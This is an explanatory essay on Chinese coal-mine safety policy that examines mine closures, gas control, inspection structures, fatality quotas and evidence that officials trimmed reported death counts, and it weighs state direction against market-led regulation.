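# Does centralized state direction help or hinder safety in high-risk industries?

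## What state direction means and how safety is compared

Industrial safety policy covers the rules, inspections, incentives and penalties meant to limit deaths in dangerous work such as coal mining and chemical manufacture. Under state direction, the government goes beyond general law and controls an industry through targets, orders, appointments or ownership. It can set a safety target, shut a site by decree or dismiss an official after an accident. In a market-led industry, most operators are private, and regulators, liability, insurance, unions and publicity press them to operate safely. Which arrangement protects people better is an old question in mining and manufacturing, and governments now face a version of it with the companies that build the most capable AI models. Much of the evidence comes from China, whose government has rebuilt its controls on mining several times since 1949.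 By 2014 the country dug about half the world's coal, according to The Economist's *Mining safety* (2015).

### Four roles of the state

A government can act on a dangerous industry in four ways. It can make rules, by writing standards and granting licences, and it can inspect for compliance. It can also set targets for output or deaths and hold managers or officials to them, or own the operator and either run it or appoint the people who do. Nearly every industrial country makes rules and inspects. Target-setting and ownership make a system more state-directed, and countries combine all four in ways that the usual labels don't describe well.

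Rule-making looks much the same everywhere, and requiring a permit before an operator may dig is ordinary regulation in any country. In August 2026, China's Ministry of Emergency Management approved new rules on coal-mine safety permits, which take effect in January 2027. Under these rules, the provinces issue the permits, according to Sxcoal's *Changes in China new coal mine safety permit rules* (2026).

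Government safety inspection can cover more of an industry in a market economy than in a planned one. American coal companies are private, but the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration has inspected their mines since 1978. Wang (2006) points out in *Regulating Death at Coalmines* that China's coal inspectorate covered only state mines until 1999. It left out the township and village mines, small pits run by or under rural governments, where most of the deaths occurred.

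Target-setting is the most distinctively Chinese of the four roles. Since 2004 Beijing has given each province a yearly ceiling on accidental deaths, a practice Jie Gao calls the fatality quota system in *Work Safety Regulation in China* (reviewed by Suttmeier, 2023). One agency could combine this role with others. The State Administration of Work Safety's duties, as listed in its 2015 budget (*2015 年度部门预算*), included drafting safety laws, inspecting industrial firms, and checking and publishing how well provinces kept to their targets.

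Classifying countries by ownership works no better. Britain, a market democracy, nationalised its coal mines in 1947. In China in the early 2000s, Wang counted 2,680 state mines against 21,759 registered township and village mines. *Regulating Death in China's Free Market* (Li and Taylor, 2008) reports that private contractors had taken over about 23,000 small mines that rural governments once owned. Where the Chinese state owns a mine, it is both owner and regulator. In September 2026 the national mine regulator told state-owned coal companies to put people with relevant professional backgrounds and practical experience into their management teams (Sxcoal, *China's safety regulator issues guidelines to strengthen work safety*, 2026).

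"State-directed" and "market-led" are therefore ends of a scale, and an industry can move along it. Wang's history of Chinese coal describes how state ownership and planning declined while law and inspection expanded. Once the mines that remained state-owned had to fund themselves from their own earnings, many let managers run shafts on short profit contracts. Those managers had as little reason to spend on ventilation as any private owner with a short lease.

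### The Chinese chain of command

Authority over workplace safety in China runs from the central government down through the provinces, cities and counties. The State Council, China's cabinet, has a Work Safety Committee that brings the ministries together. The committee's *国务院安全生产委员会成员单位安全生产工作任务分工* (2020) assigns overall safety supervision to the Ministry of Emergency Management and requires any ministry that runs an industry to look after safety in it too. Provinces, cities and counties have the same structure. Each has a government, a safety bureau and a Communist Party committee, whose secretary outranks the head of the government and shares responsibility for accidents.

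Orders come down this chain through documents and meetings. After a run of mine disasters in 2023, the ministry and the national mine regulator drafted eight "hard measures" and asked 16 central departments for comments. The Work Safety Committee issued the measures on 16 January 2024. Ten days later, Premier Li Qiang used a national video conference to press local officials to carry them out. The emergency bureau of Huainan, a coal city in Anhui province, posted the official explanation, *《关于防范遏制矿山领域重特大生产安全事故的硬措施》解读*, on its website.

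Officials along the chain are also held responsible for accidents, at least when many people die. On 22 May 2026 a gas explosion at the Liushenyu mine in Qinyuan county, Shanxi province, killed 82 people and left two missing. Zhang's *In China's coal country, party chief called to account* (2026) reports that by 3 June the authorities had called to account the county's Party chief, who had inspected the mine a few months earlier. Four days later they announced investigations of the head of the county emergency bureau and two of its enforcement officers, according to Global Times' *Three local emergency management officials placed under investigation* (2026). Liang's *Chinese safety official investigated over deadly Liushenyu Coal Mine blast* (2026) reports that a deputy director of the provincial emergency department was investigated next. In July, ABC News' *China investigates mine-safety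 official for corruption after deadly gas explosion* (2026) reported an investigation of the top mine-safety official of a major coal region. The same month the Work Safety Committee's office, the Supreme People's Court and other central bodies began a crackdown on illegal mining that aimed to make local governments strengthen accountability, according to Global Times' *China launches multi-agency campaign to crack down on illegal mining* (2026).

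### From the coal ministry to the National Mine Safety Administration

For most of the People's Republic's history, coal mine inspectors worked for the organizations that mined the coal. The government copied a three-level inspectorate from the Soviet Union in 1953. During the Great Leap Forward, the production drive that began in 1958, it abolished the system, which it saw as an obstacle to output. The system was rebuilt in 1962–63, lost again in the Cultural Revolution and restored in 1978. Wang observes that the death rate fell whenever the system worked and soared whenever it collapsed. This pattern is only suggestive, because the same upheavals also produced hundreds of hastily opened mines and paralysed public authority generally.

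Market reform then undermined the case for internal inspection, because an inspector who answered to the production side had little chance of stopping work at a state mine that could go bankrupt. At the end of 1999 the State Council decided to set up a State Administration of Coal Mine Safety with no responsibility for output, and it began work in 2000. By 2001 there was also a State Administration of Work Safety, which covered workplaces in general. Wang treats the two as one institution with two names. The institution moved directly under the State Council in 2003 and gained full ministerial rank in 2005.

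In 2018 the government merged the work-safety administration into the new Ministry of Emergency Management, alongside firefighting and disaster relief. The coal-safety agency moved with it and in September 2020 became the National Mine Safety Administration, which covers both coal and non-coal mines (Wikipedia, *National Mine Safety Administration*). The new agency's totals therefore include deaths outside coal mining. Of the 573 mine deaths it counted for 2020, 225 were in coal mines (Xinhua, *China sees 19 percent drop in mine accidents in 2020*, 2021).

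### Central and local inspectors

The 2000 reform also changed who hired and paid the inspectors. The national agency appoints and funds central inspectors. The original plan provided for about 2,800 staff in Beijing, 19 provincial bureaus and 49 regional offices, and gave inspectors the right to enter any coal mine at any hour without notice. The State Administration of Work Safety's *煤矿安全监察员管理办法* (2003) made them national civil servants and barred any organisation or person from unlawfully interfering with their work. Local inspectors answer to the government of the city or county where the mine lies. The three Qinyuan officials under investigation after the Liushenyu explosion were local inspectors.

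Central inspectors check mines, and they also check the local governments that check mines. The State Council General Office's *国务院办公厅关于印发国家煤矿安全监察局主要职责内设机构和人员编制规定的通知* (2008) strengthened this duty, and a later English summary by the Chinese government (2014) includes in it the supervision of how regions close unsafe mines. A proposed revision of the Mine Safety Law, the National Mine Safety Administration's *中华人民共和国矿山安全法（修订草案征求意见稿）* (2026), would write the division into statute:

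- Provinces would have to name a responsible supervisor for every coal and non-coal mine, and local regulators would do the yearly round of inspections.
- Central inspectors would make spot checks, act on major hazards where they find them, and refer negligent local officials to Party discipline bodies or prosecutors, who would have to report back on what they did.
- Central inspectors would investigate coal-mine accidents below the gravest class. Accidents in that class, which begins at 30 deaths, would go to the State Council or a department it authorises.
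- A regulator that wanted a mine closed for good would have to ask a local government, at county level or above, to order it.

The last provision leaves the power to impose the heaviest penalty with the authority that would lose the mine's taxes. None of these provisions is in force as a revised law. NPC Observer's *Mine Safety Law of the People's Republic of China* lists the 1992 statute as current and records a public consultation that opened on 21 May 2026, the day before the Liushenyu explosion. In October a regulator official promised only to advance a full revision during the 2026–2030 plan, according to Yicai's *国家矿山安全监察局："十五五"期间将推进全面修订矿山安全法* (2026).

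### The principal–agent problem

In economics, a principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who has different goals and better information. Chinese mining has this problem at two levels. The central government wants fewer deaths and depends on county officials to achieve that. Those officials may want the same, but they also want the mine's jobs, output and taxes. They in turn depend on the mine operator, who wants profit and knows far better than any visitor where the crews are cutting and how much gas they encounter.

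Li and Taylor report that coal brought in 70 to 75 per cent of government revenue in the poor counties of Shanxi's Luliang area. Xi County's only coal mine, where an explosion killed 36 miners in April 2004, provided about a seventh of the county's income. Officials who depended on this revenue tended to carry out safety orders only on paper. After a fatal accident in 2004, the city of Lianyuan in Hunan told all its mines to stop and overhaul their safety systems. Township governments locked up the hauling equipment and owners sent the miners home without pay, but the overhaul never happened. Some officials had also invested in mines themselves. By December 2005, 4,878 officials and heads of state enterprises had given up investments in coal mines under a central order. This is collusion, in which a regulator tolerates unsafe operation in return for money, output or favours.

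Li and Taylor doubt this account's premise that Beijing is the party that wants safety. They argue that the central government itself put growth first. It held coal prices down while demand soared, and in 2004 the country produced 1.95 billion tonnes from mines with a safe capacity of about 1.2 billion. Officials explaining the 2024 hard measures conceded that mines had also run beyond capacity in 2023, to secure the energy supply while prices were high. A county official who tolerates overproduction in such a year may be reading Beijing's wishes accurately. The problem would then lie partly with Beijing, which has not ranked its aims of growth and safety.

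Market-led systems also have information gaps, both between the regulator and the company and, within the company, between the board and the foreman. The Chinese chain adds a layer of officials whose budget may depend on the site, and they sit between the regulator and the company.

### Two death rates

Chinese mine safety is usually measured in annual deaths per million tonnes of coal produced. For 2014 The Economist gives 931 deaths and 3.9 billion tonnes, or 0.24 deaths per million tonnes. The more common measure for industry in general is deaths per 100,000 workers. For coal mining, this equals deaths per million tonnes multiplied by the millions of tonnes produced per 100,000 workers.

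*deaths per tonne = deaths per worker × workers per tonne*

Suppose a mine produces a million tonnes of coal with 1,000 miners, and one of them dies. The death rates are 1 per million tonnes and 100 per 100,000 workers. If new machinery doubles output with the same crew and still one death, the rate per tonne halves, but each miner's risk stays the same. Deaths per worker therefore come closer to measuring a miner's risk than deaths per tonne, which measure the lives lost in producing a given amount of coal.

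Deaths per tonne of coal are easy to confuse with deaths per miner. Wang compares China's 3.08 deaths per million tonnes in 2004 with 0.03 in the United States and concludes that a Chinese miner was about 100 times more likely to be killed. The gap in risk per miner was smaller, though still large, because American mines, many of them open pits, need far fewer workers for each tonne. The same article reports 3,639 Chinese coal deaths in 2004, but a rate of 3.08 on the 1.917 billion tonnes it reports implies about 5,900. The lower number is probably a count of accidents.

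Deaths remain the best thing to count. Injury counts depend on how an injury is defined and whether someone reports it, whereas a death is harder to leave unrecorded because the miner has a family and there is usually a compensation claim. Disease is harder still to count, because dust kills years after exposure, when the miner may have gone home to another province. Li and Taylor cite a study of Hunan in the 1980s in which almost as many underground miners died of pneumoconiosis, the lung disease caused by dust, as in accidents. Accident statistics leave out these disease deaths. *Geographic Distribution of Coal Enterprises and Workers Exposed to Coal Dust*, a 2020 attempt to map dust exposure, notes that basic data on the numbers of collieries and miners were lacking, which weakens any Chinese rate per worker.

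Death counts are also incomplete. Li and Taylor report that Chinese coal statistics left out workers killed on the surface, and that owners of small mines sometimes recorded one or two deaths as illness. Hiding a larger accident required the local government's help, so totals for big disasters are more trustworthy than totals for all accidents.

### What a comparison must hold constant

A raw gap between two countries' death rates is weak evidence of how they are governed, because geology alone can account for part of it. Wang describes Chinese mines as overwhelmingly underground, with thin seams and an average depth of about 400 metres that increases by some ten metres a year. More than a third had high gas content, and half had a high risk of dust explosions. An American strip mine has few of these dangers, however it is regulated.

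Wealth matters too, since richer countries can afford better equipment and their workers can turn down the worst jobs. A fair comparison therefore matches countries by stage of development, not just by year. Wang compares China with Japan this way and finds that China's main state mines in 2004 were about as safe as Japanese mines in the mid-1980s, and its local state mines about as safe as those in the mid-1970s. Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, argues that economic development, the labour market and the health of the industry were important to China's later gains, but that state commitment and policy were central to at least the speed and size of those gains.

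It is harder to decide whether to adjust for technology and mine size. If half a country's coal comes from small pits with 10 deaths per million tonnes and half from large mines with 1, the national rate is 5.5. If the government then closes small pits until they supply only a tenth of the coal, the rate drops to 1.9, although no surviving mine has become safer. A researcher who adjusts for mine size will find no improvement, because the adjustment removes the effect of the closures. That adjustment is appropriate for studying inspection inside mines, but not for studying the state's power to close them.

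Honesty of reporting is the most difficult of the four because it varies with the system under study. Wright thinks the remarkable improvement in the official Chinese figures is almost certainly real, but small accidents are easier to hide than a national trend. An American operator who fears a lawsuit has a motive to play down an accident. A Chinese operator also has a motive to do so, and a local official whose record suffers from a death may share it.

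## Coal-mining deaths in China and what brought them down

Accidents in Chinese coal mines killed more than 7,000 people in 2002, according to Green, in *China claims coal mine deaths down to record low*. The official toll for 2020 was 225, although the country mined about twice as much coal that year as in 2004. A proportionally similar fall took the United States about seventy years, from a peak of 3,242 deaths in 1907 to 106 in 1978, according to MSHA's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, the federal mine regulator's historical table. China started later and could buy gas sensors and hydraulic roof supports that were not on sale in 1907. That helps explain why its deaths fell faster, but not how much the Chinese state contributed.

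### The official figures to 2025

Officials put coal-mining deaths at 931 in 2014. China Labour Bulletin, a labour-rights group long based in Hong Kong, reported 333 for 2018 in *Deaths from coal mine accidents in China fall to new low*. For recent years, the most reliable series is the death rate per million tonnes of coal, which the National Bureau of Statistics publishes every year, most recently in its *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China on the 2025 National Economic and Social Development*. Multiplying that rate by coal output gives an approximate number of deaths.

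| Year | Coal output (billion tonnes) | Deaths per million tonnes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1.92 | 3.08 | about 5,900 |
| 2014 | 3.9 | 0.24 | 931 |
| 2020 | about 3.9 | about 0.06 | 225 |
| 2021 | 4.1 | 0.045 | about 180 |
| 2022, as first published | 4.5 | 0.054 | 245 |
| 2022, as later revised | 4.5 | about 0.076 | about 340 |
| 2023 | 4.71 | 0.094 | about 440 |
| 2024 | about 4.77 | 0.059 | about 280 |
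| 2025 | 4.83 | 0.045 | about 220 |

The year 2022 has two rows because the government revised its figures. The National Bureau of Statistics first gave a rate of 0.054. A year later it gave 0.094 for 2023 and called this a rise of 23.7 per cent, which implies a 2022 rate of about 0.076. According to a note to the 2023 figures, officials had "verified and adjusted" the accident data for 2022. The adjustment added roughly 100 deaths to a published toll of 245. The bureau did not say whether officials had found unreported deaths or had widened the definition of a mining death. If they widened it, the 2025 rate of 0.045 is a better result than the same rate in 2021, because it includes deaths that the earlier count would have left out.

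By the official figures, deaths per tonne more than doubled between 2021 and 2023 and had returned to the 2021 level by 2025. The 2026 rate is due early in 2027. The Liushenyu explosion of May 2026 will add substantially to it, since its 82 deaths equal more than a third of the 2025 toll.

### Deaths per tonne and deaths per miner

Whether coal mining is deadlier in China or the United States depends on whether deaths are measured per miner or per tonne of coal. In 2014, China had 931 deaths among about 5.8 million coal miners, or 16 per 100,000. In the United States, 20 coal miners died in 2013. If the American workforce was 80,000, the rate was 25 per 100,000, higher than China's. But American mines produced nearly 900 million tonnes in 2013, which gives 0.02 deaths per million tonnes. China's rate was 0.24, about eleven times as high.

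The two results differ because each American miner produces far more coal. The per-miner comparison is less reliable. MSHA's table counts 123,259 coal miners in 2013, including office workers, and using that count, the American rate is also 16 per 100,000. The Chinese rate may also be too low, because the official count left out surface deaths while the 5.8 million workers used to calculate the rate may include surface workers.

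With current data, the gap in deaths per tonne is smaller, but it is still unclear which country has the lower death rate per miner. Eight of 62,246 American coal miners died in 2025, or 13 per 100,000. American output was a little under half a billion tonnes, which gives about 0.017 deaths per million tonnes. China's rate of 0.045 is less than three times as high. The comparison per miner lacks a figure for China's present workforce, which has shrunk a good deal since 2014. With about 220 deaths, China's rate would match the American one if it had 1.7 million coal miners, and would be lower if it had more. If half of the 5.8 million remain, the Chinese rate is about 7.5 per 100,000. Eight deaths is a small number to base a rate on, but pooling the American figures for 2021 to 2025 gives a slightly higher rate of 15 per 100,000.

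The type of mine matters when comparing China with India and Australia. Coal India, the state-owned company that digs most of India's coal, reported 20 deaths in 2022, or 0.028 per million tonnes, according to Free Press Journal's *At 20 deaths, Coal India reports record-low fatalities at mines in 2022*. That is about half the rate China first published for that year and little more than a third of the revised rate. Most of Coal India's output comes from open pits, and its figures exclude India's other mines. Australia also relies mainly on open pits. It digs several hundred million tonnes a year and normally has fewer than ten coal-mining deaths, so its death rate is at or below the American one. China's mines are mostly underground, and these comparisons do not adjust for that.

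### Whether concealment could explain the fall

Green, reporting the 2014 figure, mentions lasting doubts about cover-ups. Local officials have had more reason to hide deaths since Beijing set provincial limits on deaths in 2004, so the share of deaths they hide may have grown as the official toll fell. But a simple calculation supports Wright's view that the improvement is real.

If Chinese mines had been as dangerous in 2020 as in 2004, when 3.08 people died for every million tonnes of coal, nearly 12,000 people would have died digging the 3.88 billion tonnes produced in 2020. Officials counted 225. Mine owners and local governments would have had to hide more than 11,700 deaths in a single year, or 98 of every 100, with families, hospitals and workmates all keeping quiet. Even if they hid nine deaths in ten, the true toll would be 2,250, or 0.58 per million tonnes, 81 per cent below the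 2004 rate. If owners were also hiding deaths in 2004, as they certainly were in some small mines, the real starting point was higher and the real fall larger.

Large accidents are harder to hide, so they provide a second check on the reported improvement. *Regulations* on accident reporting require higher-level investigation of any accident with three or more deaths, and the national agency publishes the details. *Correlational analysis of occupational accidents and the safety policies* compared these accidents with all fatal accidents from 2008 to 2021 and found that the two followed a similar trend. If the improvement had come mainly from hiding single deaths, reported small accidents should have fallen much faster than large ones.

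The government publishes only a yearly total for small accidents, so outsiders cannot check them one by one, and press reports miss many of them. The trade-news firm SX Coal's *Summary of China's main coal mine ancients in 2025* (2026) cites an unofficial tally of 15 accidents and 38 deaths for the year, while the official rate implies about 220 deaths. For 2023, the brokerage Cinda Securities had counted at least 160 deaths by 24 September, according to S&P Global (2023), against about 440 for the full year on the official rate. The government therefore reports far more deaths than outsiders have counted. No plausible error is large enough to erase the long decline, but a change of 50 or 100 deaths from one year to the next is much less certain, as the revision of 2022 shows.

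### Closing and merging mines by order

China had about 82,000 coal mines in 1997 and about 5,300 in 2019. By the end of 2023 it had around 4,300, according to China Daily, and those with a capacity above 1.2 million tonnes a year produced more than 85 per cent of the coal. The mines that disappeared were overwhelmingly small. From 1992 to 2002, township and village mines had 9.57 deaths per million tonnes of coal, against 4.30 in state mines run by local governments and 1.11 in those run by the central government. A typical village pit had few machines, weak ventilation and an owner who expected to be gone in a few years.

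The government can close mines on this scale because China's minerals belong to the state. Mine owners hold permits, which the issuing authorities can cancel. In a closure campaign, Beijing sets a minimum mine size, a deadline and often a number of mines to close. Each province then draws up a list of mines and marks each one for closure, expansion or merger. To close a mine, officials cancel its permits, cut off its electricity and explosives, remove the equipment and fill in the shaft. County and township governments do most of this work, and they lose the revenue from the closed mines.

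A merger keeps the coal in production under a new operator. The province names a large company as the buyer, and the small owner must sell or close. The buyer then redesigns several neighbouring pits as one mine, with mechanical cutting, proper ventilation and a safety staff that a village pit could never have afforded. Shanxi province took this route in 2009 and went from 2,200 coal enterprises to 130 in ten months. Most of the buyers were large state-owned groups. Beijing has since tried to keep small mines from returning. In 2022 the mine-safety agency told companies to respect a ban on new mines below 1.2 million tonnes a year in Shanxi, Inner Mongolia and Shaanxi, according to Engineering News' *China pledges to cut mining deaths after spate of accidents*.

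In 2004 the average Chinese coal mine produced under 80,000 tonnes, based on Wang's counts for the early 2000s, which add up to about 24,400 mines. In 2023 the average was about 1.1 million tonnes. American and European regulators have no comparable way to remove small mines from the industry. They can fine an unsafe mine or stop work in it, but they have to make the case for each mine, and a small operator who meets the rules may stay in business.

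### How much of the fall came from closures

Wright estimates that mine closures account for about half of the improvement. In *Challenging the emerging narrative* (2015), safety researchers Fan Geng and Joseph Homer Saleh attribute all of it to closures, arguing that China closed its worst mines and the rest did not become safer.

A rough comparison of death rates by type of mine shows that closures alone cannot explain the whole fall in China's death rate through 2020. Central state mines, the safest group, had 1.11 deaths per million tonnes from 1992 to 2002. If the government had closed every township and local state mine, and all of China's coal had come from mines that safe, the national rate would still have been 1.11. The actual rate was 0.24 in 2014 and about 0.06 in 2020, so today's mines must be much safer than even the safest group was in the 1990s.

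Wright's "about half" fits these numbers better. Between 2004 and 2020 the rate fell from 3.08 to 0.06 deaths per million tonnes. A complete switch to mines of the central-state type would have lowered it to 1.11, which is about 65 per cent of the total fall, and a partial switch would have achieved less. Closures could therefore account for most of the lives saved in the early years. The later fall from 1.11 to 0.06 was smaller in absolute terms, but it cut the remaining risk by 95 per cent, and only changes in how the surviving mines worked could have done that.

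The effect of closing mines is hard to separate from the effect of better equipment, though, especially in Shanxi. When a large company merges ten pits and rebuilds them as one mechanised mine, this appears in the statistics as ten closures and one safe mine. The new equipment makes the mine safer, but the merger provides the money for it. A researcher could reasonably attribute the gain to either closures or equipment, which may be why Wright's estimate and Geng and Saleh's differ so much.

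### Gas control, scarce labour and falling demand

Gas control is the best-supported explanation for the fall in deaths at the mines that stayed open. Methane seeps out of coal as miners cut it, and it can explode when it makes up roughly 5 to 15 per cent of the air. To prevent this, mines drill into the seam and pump out gas before cutting starts, blow more air through the tunnels, and fit sensors that cut the power when the gas level rises. According to Xinhua, 2020 was the first year since 1949 in which China had no major gas explosion. A single explosion used to kill dozens of miners, so preventing explosions greatly reduces total deaths.

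The number of workers exposed to the dangers of underground coal mining also fell, by 370,000 between 2016 and early 2022, according to officials cited in *Mine deaths down as coal output rises* (Hou, 2022). By then, 477 sections of coal-mine tunnel used automated equipment, more than 370 mines used robots, and the agency had connected all 2,611 operating coal mines to a national monitoring and warning system.

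Gas control and automation are hard to credit to the state or the market alone. The government required much of the equipment, and the mines could pay for it because they were large and, for much of the period, coal was profitable. A mine producing 20,000 tonnes a year cannot afford a gas-drainage plant, even if regulations require one.

Scarce labour, one of the causes on Wright's list, may also have helped. As China's supply of surplus rural workers ran down in the 2000s, a change economists call the Lewis turning point, employers had to compete for workers. Mines known for fatal accidents would then have had trouble hiring, which probably made owners more willing to spend on safety. But labour scarcity acts slowly and affects all dangerous industries at once, so it cannot easily explain why 2,200 companies in one province became 130 within a year. Nor can it easily explain why the death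 rate in coal jumped in 2022 and 2023, when workers had not suddenly become plentiful. In 2023 the death rate per tonne of coal rose by 23.7 per cent, while the rate for industrial, mining and commercial companies as a whole rose by 4.2 per cent.

China Labour Bulletin gives most of the credit to mine closures and falling demand for coal, which led to hundreds of thousands of lay-offs in the mid-2010s. Falling demand reduces deaths by reducing the amount of mining, but it does much less to make the remaining work safer. In the United States, the number of coal miners halved between 2013 and 2025 as power stations switched to gas, and deaths fell from 20 to 8. The death rate barely changed, from 16 per 100,000 miners in 2013 to an average of 15 in 2021 to 2025.

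In China, demand for coal recovered, but the death rate did not return to its old level. The country dug about 24 per cent more coal in 2025 than in 2014 and had about a quarter as many deaths. The slump probably also helped by making it easier to close mines. The campaign of the late 1990s aimed to cut output as well as deaths, as suggested by its slogan, "closing the pits and reducing coal production", which appears in the title of an earlier study by Wright (2007). The government loses little by closing a dangerous mine when there is too much coal. Closures were a harder choice in the years of shortage, when the country needed the coal.

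### What happens when the country runs short of coal

In the autumn of 2021 parts of China ran short of coal and electricity, and Beijing told the mines to produce more. The mine-safety agency let 207 mines expand production temporarily, which added 110 million tonnes, about half of that year's increase. Hou reports that the agency advised each of these mines individually and required their parent companies to send in special safety teams. The death rate for 2021 still fell by 24 per cent. But by December the agency's spokesperson was warning that some mines tend to sacrifice safety for output when prices are high and the end of the year is near, according to Xinhua's *China sees fewer mine accidents in first 11 months* (2021).

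Accidents and deaths rose in 2022 as China's coal output reached a record 4.5 billion tonnes. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up world energy prices and given Beijing another reason to want domestic coal. Accidents, which had fallen steadily for a decade, rose from 91 to 168, according to VOA. In the first seven months 129 miners died, and the toll for the year was 245, up 38 per cent according to S&P Global. *China's coal mine accidents rise amid push for higher production* notes that this was the highest toll in six years. The revised toll was higher still.

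The output drive is the most likely cause, although stricter reporting is another possible explanation. Accidents rose by 85 per cent and deaths by only 38 per cent, so the average accident killed about 1.5 people in 2022, down from 2 in 2021. Hurried production could have caused many more small accidents, but stricter reporting could have produced the same figures by revealing single deaths that mines had previously hidden. Stricter reporting cannot account for the large accidents that followed, however. In February 2023 an open-pit mine collapsed in Inner Mongolia and killed 53 people. Explosions killed seven people in Liaoning that summer and 11 in Shaanxi in August.

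Hou Ruining, reporting on the Shaanxi explosion for the Chinese news site Jiemian, writes that the orders had become less effective. China had closed 90 per cent of its small independent pits or changed their legal status, but many of those still open ran exactly as before. High demand and rising profits kept mines working near full capacity, and some provincial governments pressed them to keep up supplies. A pit that has joined a large group only on paper counts as a success in the closure statistics, though its miners are no safer. China Labour Bulletin argues more broadly in *Coal mine collapse in Inner Mongolia kills five, injures six* that the authorities depend on closures and on inspection campaigns after big accidents, and that the trade union should do preventive work in the mines all year.

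The government then tightened its controls again, with more safety checks in late 2023, which S&P Global expected to slow production, and the "hard measures" of January 2024. The death rate fell by 37 per cent in 2024 and by another 24 per cent in 2025. Enforcement surely explains some of this decline. In September 2025 officials in Inner Mongolia reported that they had suspended 93 mines for producing more than their permits allowed, and shutdowns that quarter affected about 70 million tonnes of capacity, according to Caixin Global's *China's coal output hits record as growth slows under clampdown* (2026).

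The timing makes it hard to judge the government's resolve. Coal was plentiful again by 2025, as Reuters' *China 2025 coal output hits record high as cheap supply drives stockpiling* (2026) reports, and prices had fallen, so limiting output suited the industry as well as the inspectors. Mining profits were down 47 per cent over the first eleven months of the year. Stopping overproduction also works against safety in one way, because each mine the state shuts raises the price of coal, and so the profit other mines can make by digging more than their permits allow. As the shutdowns took hold, the benchmark price at the port of Qinhuangdao climbed to 830 yuan a tonne in mid-November, before dropping to 698 by late December. The Liushenyu mine, where gas exploded six months later, is in Shanxi, which had merged its coal companies faster than any earlier campaign had done.

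## Death quotas and officials' promotions

While closures and mergers changed which mines China had, the death ceilings that Beijing introduced in 2004 put pressure on the officials who oversaw the mines. In many provinces, a local official could not be promoted if deaths in their area exceeded its share of the provincial ceiling. This was a very pure form of state direction, because the ceilings limited deaths but left officials to decide how to make work safer.

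### From a national target to a city's share

On 9 January 2004 the State Council issued a decision on work safety, which aimed for China to match other middle-income countries by 2020. According to Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, the Work Safety Committee set a first-year national target of cutting accidental deaths by 2.5 per cent. The committee and the State Administration of Work Safety then turned the target into ceilings for each province.

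A province had several ceilings. One covered all accidental deaths, and others covered single industries such as coal mining, construction, chemicals, fireworks and railways. There were separate ceilings for accidents with at least three deaths and for those with at least ten. Road deaths and fire deaths also had ceilings, whether or not the victims were at work. Road deaths made up nearly 80 per cent of the overall count, so a governor's total depended far more on traffic than on mines.

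Each province had to write its own plan for staying under the ceilings and report its deaths every quarter. The safety agency released the figures alongside the year's ceilings, and the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, printed them.

From 2005 the provinces divided their death ceilings among their cities. Some provincial leaders added a "no safety, no promotion" rule, which barred local officials from promotion if their area exceeded its ceiling. Guangdong adopted the first such rule in 2005, others followed several years later, and 20 of the 31 provinces had one by June 2015. A bar on promotion is much harsher than a low mark for safety in an official's evaluation, because fast growth can offset the low mark but not the bar. In one Guangdong city, safety at work and social order together carried 10 per cent of the marks in the leaders' 2009 evaluation, according to Shi and Xi's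 *Race to Safety*.

Reported deaths across all categories fell by about 45 per cent between 2005 and 2012, or nearly 8 per cent a year, far exceeding the system's first target.

### Looking for doctored totals

Officials could lower a death total in several ways without preventing any deaths. A person hurt in a road crash counted towards the road ceiling only if they died within seven days, so officials in a province near its limit had a reason to keep victims alive for a week. Some local governments left out deaths at unlicensed firms. In 2007 the safety agency issued a note explaining that these counted as workplace deaths, but the note had no legal force. These methods did not amount to outright concealment, which Yang, Krul and Sims studied using a dataset of 180 cases.

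To find out whether provinces were understating their deaths, Fisman and Wang collected the published figures for 2005 to 2012 and obtained data for some missing quarters from the agency. They divided each province's reported deaths for the year by its ceiling. A ratio above 1 means the province exceeded its ceiling.

Suppose 103 people die in a province with a ceiling of 100, a true ratio of 1.03. If officials leave out three deaths, the province reports 100 and meets its target. Nobody could detect this from the one figure, since another province might honestly have had 100 deaths. Trimming can be detected across many provinces, though. Chance largely decides whether a year ends with 99 deaths or 102, so honest totals just under the ceiling should be about as common as honest totals just over it. Suppose ten provinces have true totals of 98 to 100 and ten have true totals of 101 to 103.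 If eight of the ten over the ceiling trim their figures to meet the target, 18 provinces will report 98 to 100 and only two will report 101 to 103. A graph of the reports will drop sharply just above the ceiling.

The economist Justin McCrary devised the standard test for such a drop. It estimates how common values are at the line twice, using only the data from one side each time, and compares the two estimates. For overall deaths, Fisman and Wang found a logarithmic gap of −2.72, which means that totals just over the ceiling were only about a fifteenth as common as totals just under it. The z-statistic was −4.23, and random noise would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand samples. Every other category of death also had a significant break at the ceiling.

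The timing also points towards manipulation. Fisman and Wang repeated the test on deaths up to the end of September, looking for a break at 75 per cent of the annual ceiling, and found one only for coal. For most kinds of accident, the break appeared only in the last quarter, when the annual result was about to be settled.

### Real effort or manipulation

Deaths could also show a break at the ceiling without any false reporting. If a province has nearly reached its ceiling for coal deaths by November, the governor can order the mines to stop for the rest of the year, which keeps the total under the ceiling because fewer miners are at risk. That may explain part of the break for coal, but it fits road deaths badly because a governor can't halt traffic. The breaks were also smallest for fires and for accidents with three or more deaths, which are harder to reclassify or hide. Manipulation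 would produce that pattern, but there is no obvious reason why a real safety drive would.

However, Fisman and Wang do not conclude that the ceilings saved no lives. They had no independent count of deaths and no reliable data on output or safety spending, so they could not separate real improvement from manipulation. Both may have happened if, for example, a province cut its deaths substantially and then left the last few out of its reported count. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman advised anyone who sets such incentives to consider the inspector's position and expect both safer work and manipulated measures. Hon Chan and Jie Gao had reached a similarly mixed view in *Death versus GDP!* (2012). They credited the quotas with some gains in safety but found that they also encouraged dishonest reporting.

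The density test also can't measure how many deaths went unreported. Reporting 103 deaths as 100 may decide an official's career, but it understates the toll by only about 3 per cent. In coal mining, where concealment can't plausibly account for the whole decline in deaths, trimming counts to meet the ceiling is compatible with a large real improvement in safety.

There is more reason to doubt the other official figures. China reported 98,738 road deaths in 2005, or 7.6 per 100,000 people, about half the American rate. That comparison is a little unfair, because China had far fewer cars per person. The workplace death rate is harder to explain. It was 1.8 per 100,000 people, almost exactly the American rate, although China was much poorer and its mines were far more dangerous. Fisman and Wang take both figures as signs of large-scale under-reporting from the start of the programme.

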